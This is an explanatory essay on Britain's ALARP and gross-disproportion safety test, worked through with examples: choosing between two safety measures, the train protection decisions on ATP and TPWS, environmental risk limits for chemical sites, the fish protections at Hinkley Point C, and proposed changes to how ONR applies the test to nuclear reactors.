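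For example, suppose a measure costs €60,000, lasts 20 years and prevents an accident that would kill two people, with a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. It would prevent an expected 0.004 deaths, at a cost of €15 million per fatality averted. The ratio is 4.8. A British company could make its own case for a factor of 3 or 4 and then refuse the measure. An Irish company could also refuse, but it would know in advance that the regulator demands a strong justification for refusing at that ratio.

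How much a company must spend depends on both the disproportion factor and the value it multiplies. A factor of 10 requires spending up to £12.5 million per fatality averted with HSE's 2004 value, and up to £25 million with UKOPA's. Haine (2015), in *As Low As Reasonably Practicable (ALARP) Risk-informed Decision Framework*, a staff paper for California's utilities regulator, argued that a regulator should choose the two numbers together, since a larger factor can compensate for a low value of life. BP once used criteria without a factor. According to Rushton, these criteria, published in 1994, treated a measure as worthwhile below $1 million per life saved and as not worthwhile above $10 million, except in extraordinary circumstances. The calculated cost of valves to isolate undersea pipelines was £80 million per life saved.

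Such results were common. Rushton estimated that cost-benefit analysis supported perhaps one in ten plausible proposals for reducing risk. Rushton also wrote that it had brought "some limited improvement in risk", but put a question mark after the phrase. The analysis may have been more useful for helping engineers explain their judgement to managers. Because good practice comes first, the proposals that reach this stage are mostly extras, and a low success rate does not mean that the sites were neglecting safety.

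### Choosing between two measures

So far, the choice has been between adopting a measure and doing nothing. Now suppose the operator of a new plant can install either of two systems, but not both. System A costs 10 and averts harm worth 8. System B costs 100 and averts harm worth 12. These units could be thousands of pounds. The disproportion factor is 10.

| Comparison | Extra cost | Extra harm averted | Ratio | Result |
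|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against nothing | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | Required |
| B against nothing | 100 | 12 | 8.3 | Required |
| B against A | 90 | 4 | 22.5 | May refuse |

Both systems pass the test when the operator compares them with doing nothing. But the operator does not have to install B, the safer of the two, because choosing it over A would cost another 90 to avert another 4 of harm, which fails the test.

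HSE's guidance supports comparing each system with doing nothing. HID tells inspectors to evaluate every option, and every combination of options, "against the same baseline case". The operator must implement every option that is reasonably practicable, and HSE cannot accept a less protective option on the grounds that it is significantly cheaper. Under this wording, the operator must install B. Without this rule, an operator could buy the cheapest part of a good safety system and then argue that the rest added too little.

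The case for comparing B with A is that the extra 90 spent on B has to achieve something. Suppose a supplier adds a useless component costing 65 to system A. The package costs 75 and averts harm worth 8, a ratio of 9.4, so it still passes when compared with doing nothing. HSE's ban on counting deluxe features would rule out this component, but not one that helped slightly. Multiplying the harm averted by 10 and subtracting the cost gives 70 for A and 20 for B, so A is the better choice even for someone who gives safety ten times its money value. Haine's description of the test fits this reasoning, since it has spending continue until its cost is grossly disproportionate to the incremental reduction in risk.

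The Irish regulator, then called CER, left more room for judgement in its guidance on choosing between two measures that a company cannot install together. If the more expensive one reduces risk less, the company can choose the cheaper one. If the more expensive one reduces risk more, the company may need a full quantitative analysis, and it can choose the cheaper one only if it is sufficiently certain that the remaining risk is ALARP. CER did not specify which ratio should decide the choice.

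The choice of baseline can matter more than the choice of factor. For a rural pipeline, another of UKOPA's examples, laying slabs has a ratio of 10.1 and relaying the pipe with thicker walls has a ratio of 24.9, both measured against leaving the pipeline alone. UKOPA calls the slabs borderline and the thicker pipe grossly disproportionate. Measured against the slabs, the thicker pipe costs £15,625 more a year and prevents only 0.0000316 more casualties, which gives a ratio of nearly 200.

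Under HSE's position, the answer also depends on whether the plant is new or already built. At the design stage, HSE's wording requires B. If an old plant already has A, the operator has spent the 10 and would have to pay the full 100 to avert another 4 of harm, a ratio of 25. HSE accepts that a measure it would require at a new plant may not be reasonably practicable at an existing one, so this operator could probably keep A.

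If new housing brought more people near the plant and raised the extra harm that B would avert from 4 to more than 10, the operator would have to replace A. Goose advised companies to keep a costed list of the measures they had rejected, so that they could tell planners quickly what a new development would cost them.

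## Automatic train braking: when public concern has no price

HSE's chemical plant example left out public alarm. In the 1990s, that harm was central to a dispute over whether Britain's trains should brake automatically at red signals. Systems that could do this cost far more than the price put on the deaths and injuries they would prevent. The government rejected one system on those grounds in 1995, then made a simpler one compulsory in 1999.

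The hazard is a driver missing a red signal, which the industry calls a signal passed at danger, or SPAD. *The future for UK train protection systems*, Dyer's summary of the official inquiry into the subject, reports 771 SPADs in 1994–95 and 596 in 1999–2000. They led to less than one fatal accident every two years. Trains already had a device that sounded a warning and braked if the driver did not respond, but the driver could cancel the warning and carry on.

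Automatic Train Protection (ATP) checks a train's speed continuously and brakes if the train is going too fast for the track or the signals ahead. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) acts only at certain places. Two loops on the track before a signal form a speed trap. The first loop starts a timer on the train, and if the train reaches the second loop too soon while the signal is red, the brakes come on. Another pair of loops at the signal stops any train that passes it at red.

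TPWS can stop a train travelling at 74 mph within the usual 200-yard safety margin beyond the signal, if the train's brakes are good enough. About a third of the network's mileage allowed speeds above 75 mph. The inquiry expected TPWS to cut the likelihood of deaths from SPADs by about two-thirds.

### The figures

The inquiry into the 1988 Clapham crash, which killed 35 people, recommended ATP, and British Rail planned to install it everywhere, although it would not have prevented that crash. Trials on two lines showed that the technology worked but was poor value for money. *The economics of railway safety* (Evans, 2013) gives the costs and benefits of both systems over 20 years. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the others, with each injury counted as a fraction of a fatality.

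| | ATP, 1994 | TPWS, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | £482 million | £550 million |
| Savings from less damage and disruption | £32 million | £40 million |
| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | £25 million | £59 million |
| Value of preventing a fatality | £784,000 | £1.25 million |
| Fatalities prevented | 32 | 47 |
| Net cost per fatality averted | £14 million | £11 million |
| Net cost divided by value of deaths and injuries prevented | 18 | 8.6 |

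ATP appears to prevent fewer deaths than TPWS only because Evans discounted the ATP figures at 8 per cent a year and did not discount the TPWS figures. If ATP's benefits were spread evenly over the 20 years, the undiscounted total would be about 65 deaths prevented. British Rail put the net cash cost at £759 million, according to Hansard (1996). That is about £12 million per death prevented, still 15 times the value then placed on preventing a death.

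The £14 million figure was in circulation at the time, and BBC News (1999) quoted it after the Ladbroke Grove crash. Even a disproportion factor of 10 would not have required ATP. In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, decided against installing it across the network. He told Parliament that the accidents ATP would prevent caused about 3 per cent of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides (Hansard, 1995). The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, had advised him that other safety investments would probably save more lives and give better value. He also asked for cheaper ways to tackle the same accidents, and one of these became TPWS.

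TPWS is a closer case. The law would already have required it with a factor of 10, but a company could have refused with a factor of 2 or 3. HSE's rules of thumb do not settle which factor to use. The low risk to any one passenger suggests a small factor, but the possibility of a crash killing dozens of people suggests a large one.

HSE's own assessment of TPWS used a higher value for preventing a fatality, £2.65 million in 1997–98 prices. Hansard (2002) gives the rail industry's rough equivalent as £3.46 million in 2002–03 prices, for accidents with multiple deaths or risks close to intolerable. At that value, TPWS costs only about three times its benefits. HSE later stopped encouraging a higher value for rail than for roads, after research into what people would pay and expert evidence to the Ladbroke Grove inquiry.

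### Two crashes and a new law

On 19 September 1997 a high-speed train ran through signals at Southall at about 125 mph and hit empty freight wagons, killing seven passengers. The train's ATP was switched off, and so was its older warning system. A judge fined the operator £1.5 million, then a record for a health and safety offence, as Railway Gazette reported. ATP would have prevented the crash if it had been on, but TPWS would not have.

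The government decided in 1998 to make TPWS compulsory. Ministers made *The Railway Safety Regulations 1999* on 30 July 1999. The Regulations banned trains from running without a train protection system in service. The industry had until 2004 to install TPWS. The Regulations also banned an old type of carriage, the Mark I, from 2003, and carriages with hinged passenger doors from 2005, according to the law firm CMS (1999).

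The Ladbroke Grove crash came two months after ministers signed the Regulations, so it cannot have prompted them. On 5 October 1999 a Thames Trains service passed a red signal and collided almost head-on with a high-speed train, killing 31 people. TPWS would have prevented this collision. Railtrack, which ran the tracks, then promised to finish installing TPWS by 2003, a year early.

The crash also reopened the argument about full ATP. Railway Gazette reported that Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the crash, found Thames Trains' 1998 decision not to fit it "reasonable". Even after the crash, Evans told BBC News that rejecting ATP for the whole network had been correct.

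Cullen and Professor John Uff, who had led the Southall inquiry, then held a joint inquiry into train protection. In their March 2001 report, they concluded that safety decisions should take cost-benefit analysis into account but not rest on it alone. They expected any future ATP system to cost many times what such an analysis would support, yet found a general consensus in favour of one. They did not judge whether either system passed a cost-benefit test, and they left the government to decide whether to spend the money on train protection or on other rail and road safety schemes.

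The joint inquiry supported TPWS as a stopgap, despite reservations about how well it would work. It wanted regulations to require all trains running at over 100 mph to have a newer form of ATP, the European Train Control System (ETCS), by 2010. It did not trust a fragmented industry to install ETCS promptly by itself. Under the existing rules, Railtrack could impose new safety requirements on other companies only if those requirements were reasonably practicable.

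### Was public horror a missing harm?

The table includes deaths, injuries, damage and disruption. It leaves out how a crash frightens other passengers and damages trust in the companies and regulators responsible for safety. On one reading, this fear and loss of trust are real harms, and the government was right to act on them. HSE's guidance supports giving weight to large accidents. In a passage quoted in Arup's *Costs and Benefits of Safety Interventions* (2025), HSE tells inspectors that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each.

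TPWS would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test only if the public concern it prevented were worth at least £451 million over 20 years. This break-even value is about £23 million a year, or 40p a year for each person in Britain. Paying that much for fewer disasters does not seem absurd, but campaigners against many other feared risks could ask for the same amount.

Other governments have paid much more. The US Congress made a form of ATP compulsory in 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people. Officials estimated its safety benefits at 5 per cent of its $13.2 billion cost. The Federal Railroad Administration wrote that Congress had "in effect set its own value" on the system. By 2009, ATP covered 99 per cent of track in the Netherlands and 90 per cent in Germany. These choices are weak evidence about the size of the harm, because politicians also have reason to fear blame for a crash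 they could have prevented.

Surveys are better evidence, and they weigh against paying more to prevent each death. Evans describes three major British studies, all of which found that deaths in large accidents should carry no premium. One found that people valued preventing rail and road deaths about equally, even in the aftermath of Ladbroke Grove. Jack (2017), in *Railway industry guidance on managing risks*, reports a similar result for deaths that people especially dread, such as those in a fire. But the surveys do not rule out a separate harm, because they asked about the value of preventing different kinds of death. A person could value all deaths equally and still be frightened by a crash or lose trust in the railway.

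### Where else the money could have gone

The other reading is that the government spent money on the risk people feared most when it could have saved more lives elsewhere. In 2000–2009, train collisions and derailments caused 8.4 per cent of deaths on Britain's railways, excluding trespassers and suicides, while accidents at level crossings caused 38.8 per cent. If the government could have spent the £510 million net cost of TPWS on measures costing £1.25 million per fatality averted, it would have prevented about 408 deaths instead of 47. The other 361 deaths would have happened separately and with little publicity, but they would have mattered just as much.

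This comparison assumes that enough cheap measures were available, which a large share of deaths at level crossings does not prove. Evans notes that most of Britain's crossings have no active warnings and little traffic, and that each carries too small a risk to justify more than minor upgrades. Nor had anyone promised to spend the money on other safety measures if TPWS did not go ahead. Still, the Health and Safety Commission had advised in 1995 that better investments existed, and taxpayers were likely to bear most of the cost of TPWS. A government that pays for both roads and railways should be able to explain why it spends £11 million to prevent a death on the railways but about £1 million to prevent one on the roads.

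The critics of the spending are right if only deaths and injuries count. Anyone who defends TPWS on an ordinary cost-benefit test has to argue that public concern was worth roughly £450 million, although nobody had measured its value. ATP had a higher ratio of cost to benefit, so its supporters had to make an even larger claim.

### What TPWS has achieved

Evans found that no fatal accident of the kind ATP prevents had occurred between 2003, when the industry finished installing TPWS, and early 2012. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because such accidents were already rare. If they had continued at one every three years, the chance of eight years without one would still have been about 7 per cent. An article in RAIL cites an industry model in which the remaining risk from these collisions is 0.55 deaths a year, or about one fatal accident every seven years.

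RSSB's *Train Protection Strategy* (2024) estimates that TPWS has reduced the risk from SPADs, speeding and collisions with buffers by 60 per cent, close to what the joint inquiry expected. The number of SPADs fell to 288 in 2023–24, but TPWS probably explains only part of the fall, because its train stop acts only after a train has passed the signal. TPWS also cannot improve a train's grip on slippery rails, and poor grip contributed to collisions at Salisbury in 2021 and Talerddig in 2024.

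The stopgap has lasted much longer than planned. The joint inquiry wanted it used for no more than ten years, according to *Signalling system evolution and historical context*, a history from the rail regulator. RSSB now expects the move to ETCS to take about 30 years and says full coverage may not be justifiable on some parts of the network.

### Who may count public concern

The rail industry's guidance on safety decisions, *Taking Safe Decisions*, leaves public concern to the government. Jack, who was a director at RSSB, explains the reasoning behind the 2008 edition. When a company decides what the law requires, it should use the standard value of preventing a fatality, not a multiple of it, and should ignore public anxiety. It may choose to spend more than the law requires for commercial reasons. Ministers can respond to public anxiety because voters elected them, and Jack gives the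 1999 Regulations as an example.

Under this division, companies don't have to guess how angry the public will be after a crash. Jack argues that fear of prosecution under political pressure had made the industry too cautious, at the taxpayer's expense. The weakness of the division is that nobody has a duty to count the harm if ministers do nothing, and ministers who do act don't have to say what value they put on it.

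The 2008 edition also gave "gross" a narrower role than HSE does. If a measure cost more than its safety benefit, the company was to use professional judgement to decide whether the difference was gross, paying particular attention to uncertainty and the range of possible consequences. Unlike in HSE's approach, the total risk that a group of people faced did not affect this judgement.

Evans would go further and drop the requirement for gross disproportion. The miner's widow in *Edwards* received £984, about £27,000 in 2009 prices, while the official value of preventing a fatality in 2009 was £1.59 million. Evans supposes that the judges had the low compensation figure in mind and asked for gross disproportion to make up for it. This is speculative, since the judges put no price on the miner's life. The rail regulator replied that Parliament would have used different words in 1974 if it had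 wanted a different test.

According to Gilmartin's *Is there a balance between safety and costs?*, *Taking Safe Decisions* is still the industry's framework and has the regulator's support. RSSB still tells companies to apply the gross disproportion test. But Arup found that Network Rail, which now runs the tracks, had no clear view of which disproportion factors to use, except for level crossings. Arup recommended a common approach, checked against HSE's rules of thumb.

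Network Rail introduced a new cost-benefit tool in July 2025 and has since used it on TPWS. After the Salisbury collision, accident investigators had asked the company to reconsider its decision not to modify older TPWS equipment. Network Rail concluded that the changes were not reasonably practicable and would not have dealt with the slippery rails (Godfrey and Hines, 2026, *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*).

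## Polluted rivers and Hinkley Point C's fish: when damage to nature has no price

A chemical spill can ruin a river without hurting anyone, and British safety regulators have no standard value for a dead fish or a poisoned kilometre of water. Operators of major chemical sites still have to decide how much to spend on preventing spills. Their industry and its regulators partly solve this by limiting how often each level of damage may happen. At Hinkley Point C, the nuclear power station that EDF is building in Somerset, people argued over whether protecting fish was worth hundreds of millions of pounds. That dispute fell under a law that treats cost quite differently from ALARP.

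### Limits on frequency

The Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) regulations require operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit the harm to people and the environment. The COMAH Competent Authority, the group of regulators that enforces them, treats this as a duty to reduce the risk to ALARP. The usual method for environmental harm comes from *Environmental Risk Tolerability for COMAH Establishments*, a guideline from the Chemical and Downstream Oil Industries Forum (CDOIF), in which companies, trade unions and regulators work together. Operators may use another method, but regulators prefer this one, according to Nicholls and Ritchie's *Addressing the Challenges of Applying the CDOIF Guideline for Environmental Risk Tolerability* (2018).

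The operator works through six steps:

1. List the "receptors" that pollution from the site could reach, such as a river, a nature reserve, a drinking water source or a rare species.
2. Rate the severity of the worst credible harm to each receptor from 1 to 4, assuming that nothing contains the spill. For a river, the rating is 2 if its official quality falls by one class over 2 to 10 km, 3 for 10 to 200 km, and 4 for more than 200 km.
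3. Rate the duration from 1 to 4, according to how long the receptor would take to recover without human help. For most surface water, the ratings above 1 begin at one, ten and twenty years.
4. Combine the two ratings into a consequence level from A to D. If either rating is 1, the harm is not a major accident to the environment, and other environmental laws apply.
5. Add up the yearly likelihoods of all the independent accidents on the site that could do at least that much harm to the receptor.
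6. Compare the total with the limits for that level.

| Level | Example: river loses one quality class | Intolerable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 km for 3 years | 1 in 100 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| B | 50 km for 3 years | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| C | 300 km for 3 years | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in a million a year |
| D | 300 km for 15 years | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 10 million a year |

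CDOIF derived the limits from government guidance of the 1990s and checked them against ten years of British accident data. The limits are judgements about what society should put up with. The limit for level C is twice as strict as HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 or more people. But deaths, unlike damage to nature, also have a price, so the ALARP calculation can push the risk to people well below HSE's limit. The stricter limit for level C therefore doesn't mean that regulators value 300 km of river above 50 lives.

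### A warehouse fire beside a river

In one of CDOIF's examples, a chemical tank and a warehouse are near the same receptor. Suppose the receptor is a river. If the warehouse caught fire, water from the fire hoses would wash chemicals into the river and lower its quality by one class over 15 km for three years. This harm has severity 3 and duration 2, which makes it level B.

CDOIF's illustrative likelihood for the fire is one in 1,000 a year. A collapse of the tank, also at level B, adds one in a million. The total is just above the limit, so the risk would be intolerable without protection. But the site has a barrier to catch contaminated water, with a one-in-ten chance of failing. The barrier reduces the total to about one in 10,000 a year, inside the tolerable region.

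The operator first needs prices when it decides whether a further measure is reasonably practicable. CDOIF suggests pricing the harm mainly by what it would cost to put right, including cleaning the water and restocking the fish. The operator can add fines and compensation claims from fisheries and other businesses.

Suppose all this comes to £5 million. A second catchment basin would last 25 years and remove 90 per cent of the remaining risk. Its benefit, B, is £5 million × 1/10,000 × 0.9 × 25, or £11,250.

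As in HSE's guidance, the disproportion factor falls from 10 at the intolerable boundary to 1 at the broadly acceptable one, and the operator must justify the factor it chooses in between. One in 10,000 is halfway between the two boundaries on a logarithmic scale. If the factor falls by equal amounts along that scale, it is 5.5 at the halfway point and the spending limit is about £61,900. If it falls by equal proportions, it is 3.2 and the limit is about £35,600. A £50,000 basin would be compulsory only in the first case.

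Neither limit includes the loss of wildlife during the three years before the river recovers, because CDOIF's list of costs has no entry for it. The operator can instead calculate a break-even value, which is the least that loss would have to be worth for the test to require the basin. Ecologists and accountants could then debate whether the loss is worth that much. With a £100,000 basin and a factor of 5.5, the test would require the basin only if the accident did at least £8.1 million of harm. That is £3.1 million more than the repair bill and claims, or about £68,000 per kilometre of damaged river per year.

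Repair costs are least useful as a measure of harm when the damage is permanent. If a spill wiped out a population that nobody could restore, there might be little to spend on repairs, and the calculated benefit of preventing it could be smaller than for a spill that could be cleaned up. The frequency limits partly correct this, since they are stricter for longer-lasting harm. When a risk is intolerable, CDOIF expects the operator to reduce it "almost irrespective of the costs". In the tolerable region, the operator still has to rely on the price, so preventing irreparable damage could be valued at zero even after the repair cost is multiplied by ten.

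### The price of a fish at Hinkley Point C

Hinkley Point C will take in 132,000 litres of water a second from the Severn estuary to cool its machinery, and fish will come in with the water. Fingleton (2025), in *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report commissioned by the prime minister, used the plant's fish protections as an example of disproportionate regulation. There are three:

| Protection | Purpose | Cost |
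|---|---|---|
| Low-velocity intake heads | Slow the incoming water so that fish can swim away | £500 million |
| Fish recovery and return system | Carry fish that do enter back to the sea | £150 million |
| Acoustic fish deterrent | Use sound to keep fish away from the intakes | £50 million |

According to Fingleton, EDF's modelling found that "these measures" would save 0.083 salmon, 0.028 sea trout, 6 river lamprey, 18 allis shad and 528 twaite shad a year. More recent estimates suggest the twaite shad figure may be below 100. Fingleton's wording suggests that all three protections together would save these fish, but *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development* (Carbonez, 2026) attributes the savings to the deterrent alone. The two readings give very different costs per fish. The table assumes a 60-year plant life and ignores running costs and discounting.

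| Fish saved per year | Cost per fish, deterrent only (£50 million) | Cost per fish, all three (£700 million) |
|---|---|---|
| 552 | £1,500 | £21,000 |
| 124 (with 100 twaite shad) | £6,700 | £94,000 |

This is a cost per physical unit of harm averted. It resembles the cost per fatality averted, but there is no official value to compare it with. If the deterrent costs £1,500 per fish and the disproportion factor is 10, an ALARP test would require it only if the average fish were worth at least £150. The ratio does not show whether a shad is worth that much. It also counts a common fish and an endangered one equally. Dividing the deterrent's whole cost by the five salmon it might save in 60 years would give £10 million per salmon, but that ignores every other fish it might save.

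The ratio is more useful for comparing two ways of saving the same thing. If removing a weir saved twaite shad at £100 each, spending £1,500 each to save them at the intakes would be hard to defend. Fingleton cites a weir on the River Monnow whose removal cost £100,000 and reopened 160 km of habitat, but converting that into a cost per fish would require knowing how many more fish survived.

Fingleton's comparison of spending on bats has a similar weakness. The HS2 railway spent £100 million on a tunnel to shield about 300 bats, which is more than £300,000 per bat even if the trains would otherwise have killed them all. A conservation charity received £180,000 for a national programme that safeguarded a habitat of over 1,100 bats. Fingleton calls the programme at least 1,000 times more efficient per bat, but the bats were of different species, and safeguarding a habitat is not the same as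 saving every bat in it from death. The gap is so large that the charity's programme may well have been better value, but the factor of 1,000 is not a reliable measure of how much better.

### The argument over the number of fish

Conservation bodies first objected to how newspapers reported the cost. In a Rivers Trust statement, *Attacking nature protections with fudged figures is not the solution*, MacAulay (2025) pointed out that the deterrent costs £50 million, not £700 million. Fingleton's own breakdown confirms this. The Institute of Fisheries Management (IFM) added that protecting the fish costs just 0.12 per cent of the plant's budget. This argument is weaker because a measure's share of a budget does not show whether its benefits justify its cost.

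The dispute over the number of fish matters more. Fingleton's list covers five migratory species and leaves out marine fish such as cod. Devon and Severn IFCA, the local fisheries regulator, called the case study "flawed" for this reason in its *Update on Hinkley Point C Nuclear Power Station, Somerset* (2026). It expects the plant to kill the equivalent of over 4.6 million adult fish a year, including 450 tonnes of cod, whiting and herring. The total is so high partly because it includes larvae and young fish, converted into the number of adults they represent (Devon and Severn IFCA, 2025).

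Slater (2026), a regional director at Natural England, the government's nature adviser, gives different totals in *Hinkley Point C*. EDF estimates that the intakes would draw in over 7 million fish a year without protection, and Slater reports that about 2.6 million would probably die even with the intake heads and the return system. If all 7 million would otherwise have died, those two protections save about 4.4 million fish a year, at roughly £2.50 per fish over 60 years. If the deterrent then prevented just 1 per cent of the remaining deaths, it would cost about £32 per fish saved.

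These figures are not a fair answer to Fingleton's either, since a young whiting cannot substitute for a rare shad, but they show that choosing which fish to count can change the ratio by a factor of thousands. Estimates by weight also vary widely. GB News' *Britain's flagship nuclear plant could face years of delays* reports an Environment Agency estimate of 44 tonnes of fish killed a year, about a tenth of the fisheries regulator's figure for three species. EDF considers even 44 tonnes too high because the estimate leaves out the deterrent.

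Tracking supports EDF more on salmon than on shad. EDF's *Trials show that Hinkley Point C's Acoustic Fish Deterrent is Highly Effective* (2026) reports that Swansea University researchers detected only two tagged salmon within a kilometre of the intakes in two years. But IFM says tracking has shown that the area around the intakes is an important feeding ground for all four British populations of twaite shad. The estimate for twaite shad makes up most of Fingleton's total, so an error in it would matter far more than one in the salmon figure.

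### Why ALARP did not decide the case

Habitats law governed the decision about the deterrent. EDF's original plans included the deterrent, and the 2013 planning consent and marine licence both required it. EDF decided in 2017 not to install it and later applied to remove the requirement. One obstacle was the safety of divers, who would have had to work on the equipment in extreme tides. An earlier design used more than 250 underwater loudspeakers.

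The environment secretary refused the application in September 2022. In its decision letter, the environment department, Defra (2022), said the main issue was whether removing the deterrent "would not adversely affect the integrity" of the protected sites in and around the estuary. Cost is not part of that question. EDF could have argued under ALARP that the expense and the danger to divers were grossly disproportionate to the harm to fish. But the Habitats Regulations require a developer whose project would still affect protected species to either prevent the harm completely or secure compensation for it, as Natural England's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) explains. A project that would damage a protected site can go ahead only if there is no alternative, the public interest is overriding and the developer provides compensation.

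ALARP can be stricter than habitats law. Once it is clear that a site's integrity is safe, the habitats regulations require no further protection, but ALARP would still require a cheap measure that reduced the remaining risk, even if that risk was very small.

Fingleton argues that the habitats test makes developers disprove hypothetical harms and leaves little or no room to ignore trivial ones. In one case, a court held that losing 0.54 per cent of a habitat was an adverse effect. Fingleton would let developers pay a fixed sum into a nature fund instead of assessing each site. The case for a strict test is that a habitat can disappear through many small losses, each too minor to justify an expensive remedy. The test also avoids putting a price on a shad. But without a price, it sets no point at which the remaining benefit is too small to justify more spending.

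### The deterrent in late 2026

EDF is now developing an ultrasonic deterrent that does not need divers. For the sea trials, researchers fitted deterrent units around two of the four intake heads, according to EDF's *Fish protection measures at Hinkley Point C*. One tagged twaite shad came within 30 metres of the heads with the system on, compared with 14 with it off. EDF puts the effectiveness at more than 90 per cent. With so few fish, the true figure could be anywhere from about 50 to nearly 100 per cent, even assuming that equal numbers of shad passed by with the system on and off.

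High-frequency sound deters shad and herring, but salmon, cod, whiting and bass respond to lower frequencies. Devon and Severn IFCA had seen no results for a low-frequency deterrent by June 2026. Natural England welcomed the shad results in May but noted the continued lack of field data for salmon and cod.

EDF believes that a successful deterrent would remove the need for further compensation, including a proposed 900 acres of new saltmarsh. It has complained that Natural England's position is disproportionate. Natural England denies demanding the saltmarsh and says it is only advising on whether the measures agreed in 2013 will work.

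The fish return system is further along than the deterrent. World Nuclear News' *Hinkley Point C completes 620-metre tunnel for fish* (2026) reported on 1 October that engineers had finished digging the system's 620-metre tunnel. EDF planned to apply for approval of the deterrent before the end of the year. The Marine Management Organisation, which licenses work at sea, will decide whether the deterrent is suitable. EDF must also submit a plan to monitor the deterrent throughout the project's life and fix it if it does not work as expected.

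## Reactor design: the regulator's practice and the move to replace "gross disproportion"

Habitats law governs EDF's fish protections at Hinkley Point C, but the safety of its reactors falls under the ALARP duty, which ONR enforces. The 2025 review that criticised the fish protections also criticised how ONR and the nuclear industry apply ALARP. Fingleton and a group of experts called the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended removing the word "gross" from the test. In March 2026 the government promised to legislate, though what it promised differed slightly from their recommendation.

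### How ONR judges a reactor

Anyone who wants to build or run a reactor must write a safety case, which sets out the hazards, the protections against them and the reasons for not doing more. Inspectors check a sample of it. ONR expects these reasons to be mainly qualitative. For example, a designer might explain that a second set of pumps would add little protection because the most likely failure would disable both sets. Most safety cases do not need a cost-benefit analysis, and a company that supplies one cannot use it to excuse poor engineering or an intolerable risk.

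Numbers have more influence on how hard inspectors press for improvements. ONR has nine numerical targets, each with two values. It regards risk above the "basic safety level" as unacceptable. It regards risk below the "basic safety objective" as broadly acceptable, and inspectors then usually stop asking for improvements. For the radiation dose that a person outside the site receives from normal operation, the level is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, which is also the legal limit, and the objective is 0.02 mSv a year. Fingleton describes current practice as applying a disproportion factor of 10 to a plant at the level and 1 to a plant at the objective.

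ONR may accept that an upgrade is not worthwhile at a plant that is certain to close within about ten years. But it typically rejects the argument that an operator should put off dismantling an old plant to save money. Discounting makes a distant cost look small, so waiting would always save money on paper.

### Whose costs and benefits count

A company can count only the costs it bears itself. ONR gives the example of two neighbouring nuclear sites with different owners, where the owner of one cannot justify refusing a safety measure by pointing to costs at the other. If one company owned both sites, it could make a combined case. A company's ability to pay does not count, but ONR accepts that having to do several jobs in order of priority can count as "time" or "trouble".

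ONR usually expects the risk side of the comparison to include the cost of cleaning up after an accident and the economic damage beyond the site. But the cost side leaves out the wider benefits lost when the plant isn't running. Suppose that fitting a safety measure keeps one of Hinkley Point C's reactors shut for an extra month. The company can count its own lost profit, but not the 400,000 tonnes of carbon that, on Fingleton's figures, gas-fired stations would emit while replacing the reactor's output, or the illness that burning the gas would cause.

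When ONR decides whether to enforce the law or grant permission, it considers some wider matters, including the public interest and whether a measure would shift risk to another company's site. It believes it has no lawful authority to weigh decarbonisation, national defence or "keeping the lights on".

Excluding the national benefits protects the people who live near the plant. They bear the risk of an accident however useful the electricity is to everyone else, and an operator that could cite the national interest could use it to refuse almost any safety measure. But people also breathe the pollution from gas power plants, and no one represents them in a safety case. Fingleton accepts that regulators cannot count these effects in individual decisions, and wants ministers to consider them when deciding which risks are tolerable.

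The UK government's response to the review, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), goes further by promising a law that would allow ONR itself to consider national security, the climate and economic growth. It leaves open whether these factors would count in the ALARP comparison or only in ONR's own decisions. If they counted in the comparison, any measure that kept a reactor shut would become easier to refuse, whether or not the test still required "gross" disproportion.

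### Filters and a fuel pool

Fingleton's two main examples of excessive caution come from the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor. Hitachi-GE submitted this design for Generic Design Assessment, in which regulators examine a reactor before anyone builds it in Britain.

During the assessment, the company added high-efficiency filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel-handling area. Fingleton says the change was expensive and cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that is the limit for the public, the filters reduced the yearly dose by 0.0001 mSv.

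To convert this into a risk, regulators use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, however small. Each millisievert adds about 0.005 per cent to a person's chance of dying of cancer. A reduction of 0.0001 mSv therefore lowers that chance by one in 200 million for each year of exposure. At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 for a fatal injury, this is worth about a penny a year to each person.

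Suppose 100,000 people each received the full reduction for 60 years. The total benefit would be about £68,000, and a disproportion factor of 10 would limit spending to about £680,000. Fingleton does not give the price of the filters. They would easily fail the gross disproportion test if they cost £5 million, but at £200,000 they would pass it with a factor of 10 and still fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. This calculation leaves out any benefit from trapping radioactive dust after an accident.

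The second dispute was about the spent fuel pool. In boiling water reactors it is normally on the operating deck, and Hitachi-GE argued from experience abroad that this was ALARP. Some ONR inspectors objected that lifting fuel to and from the pool exceeded the 30 cm lift limit used at Sizewell B. They treated that limit as relevant good practice, although Sizewell B has a fundamentally different design. The alternatives they raised included a second lifting system and a ramp that would have needed a 230-metre structure, in effect a redesign of the whole site. Some of the alternatives would have increased the risk. Regulators eventually accepted the original design, after much extra time and expense.

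Neither example is a strong argument against the word "gross". Fingleton calls the alternatives for the pool "grossly disproportionate", so the existing test already allowed the company to refuse them. The filters may well have been grossly disproportionate too. In the pool dispute, inspectors applied a rule meant for a different kind of reactor. The filters illustrate a different problem that Fingleton finds throughout the industry, which is that companies add equipment because they expect arguing with the regulator to cost more.

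### Do standards only ever rise?

Fingleton argues that these habits have turned ALARP into a ratchet. When a company builds a plant that is slightly safer than the last one, its safety case shows that the extra protection is practicable, so people begin to regard that protection as relevant good practice. The designers of the next plant then treat it as compulsory, though no one has had to show that the hazard has grown or that the protection is worth its cost.

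The dose targets have moved in the same direction. Regulators lowered the objectives in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, while estimates of how harmful radiation is had hardly changed.

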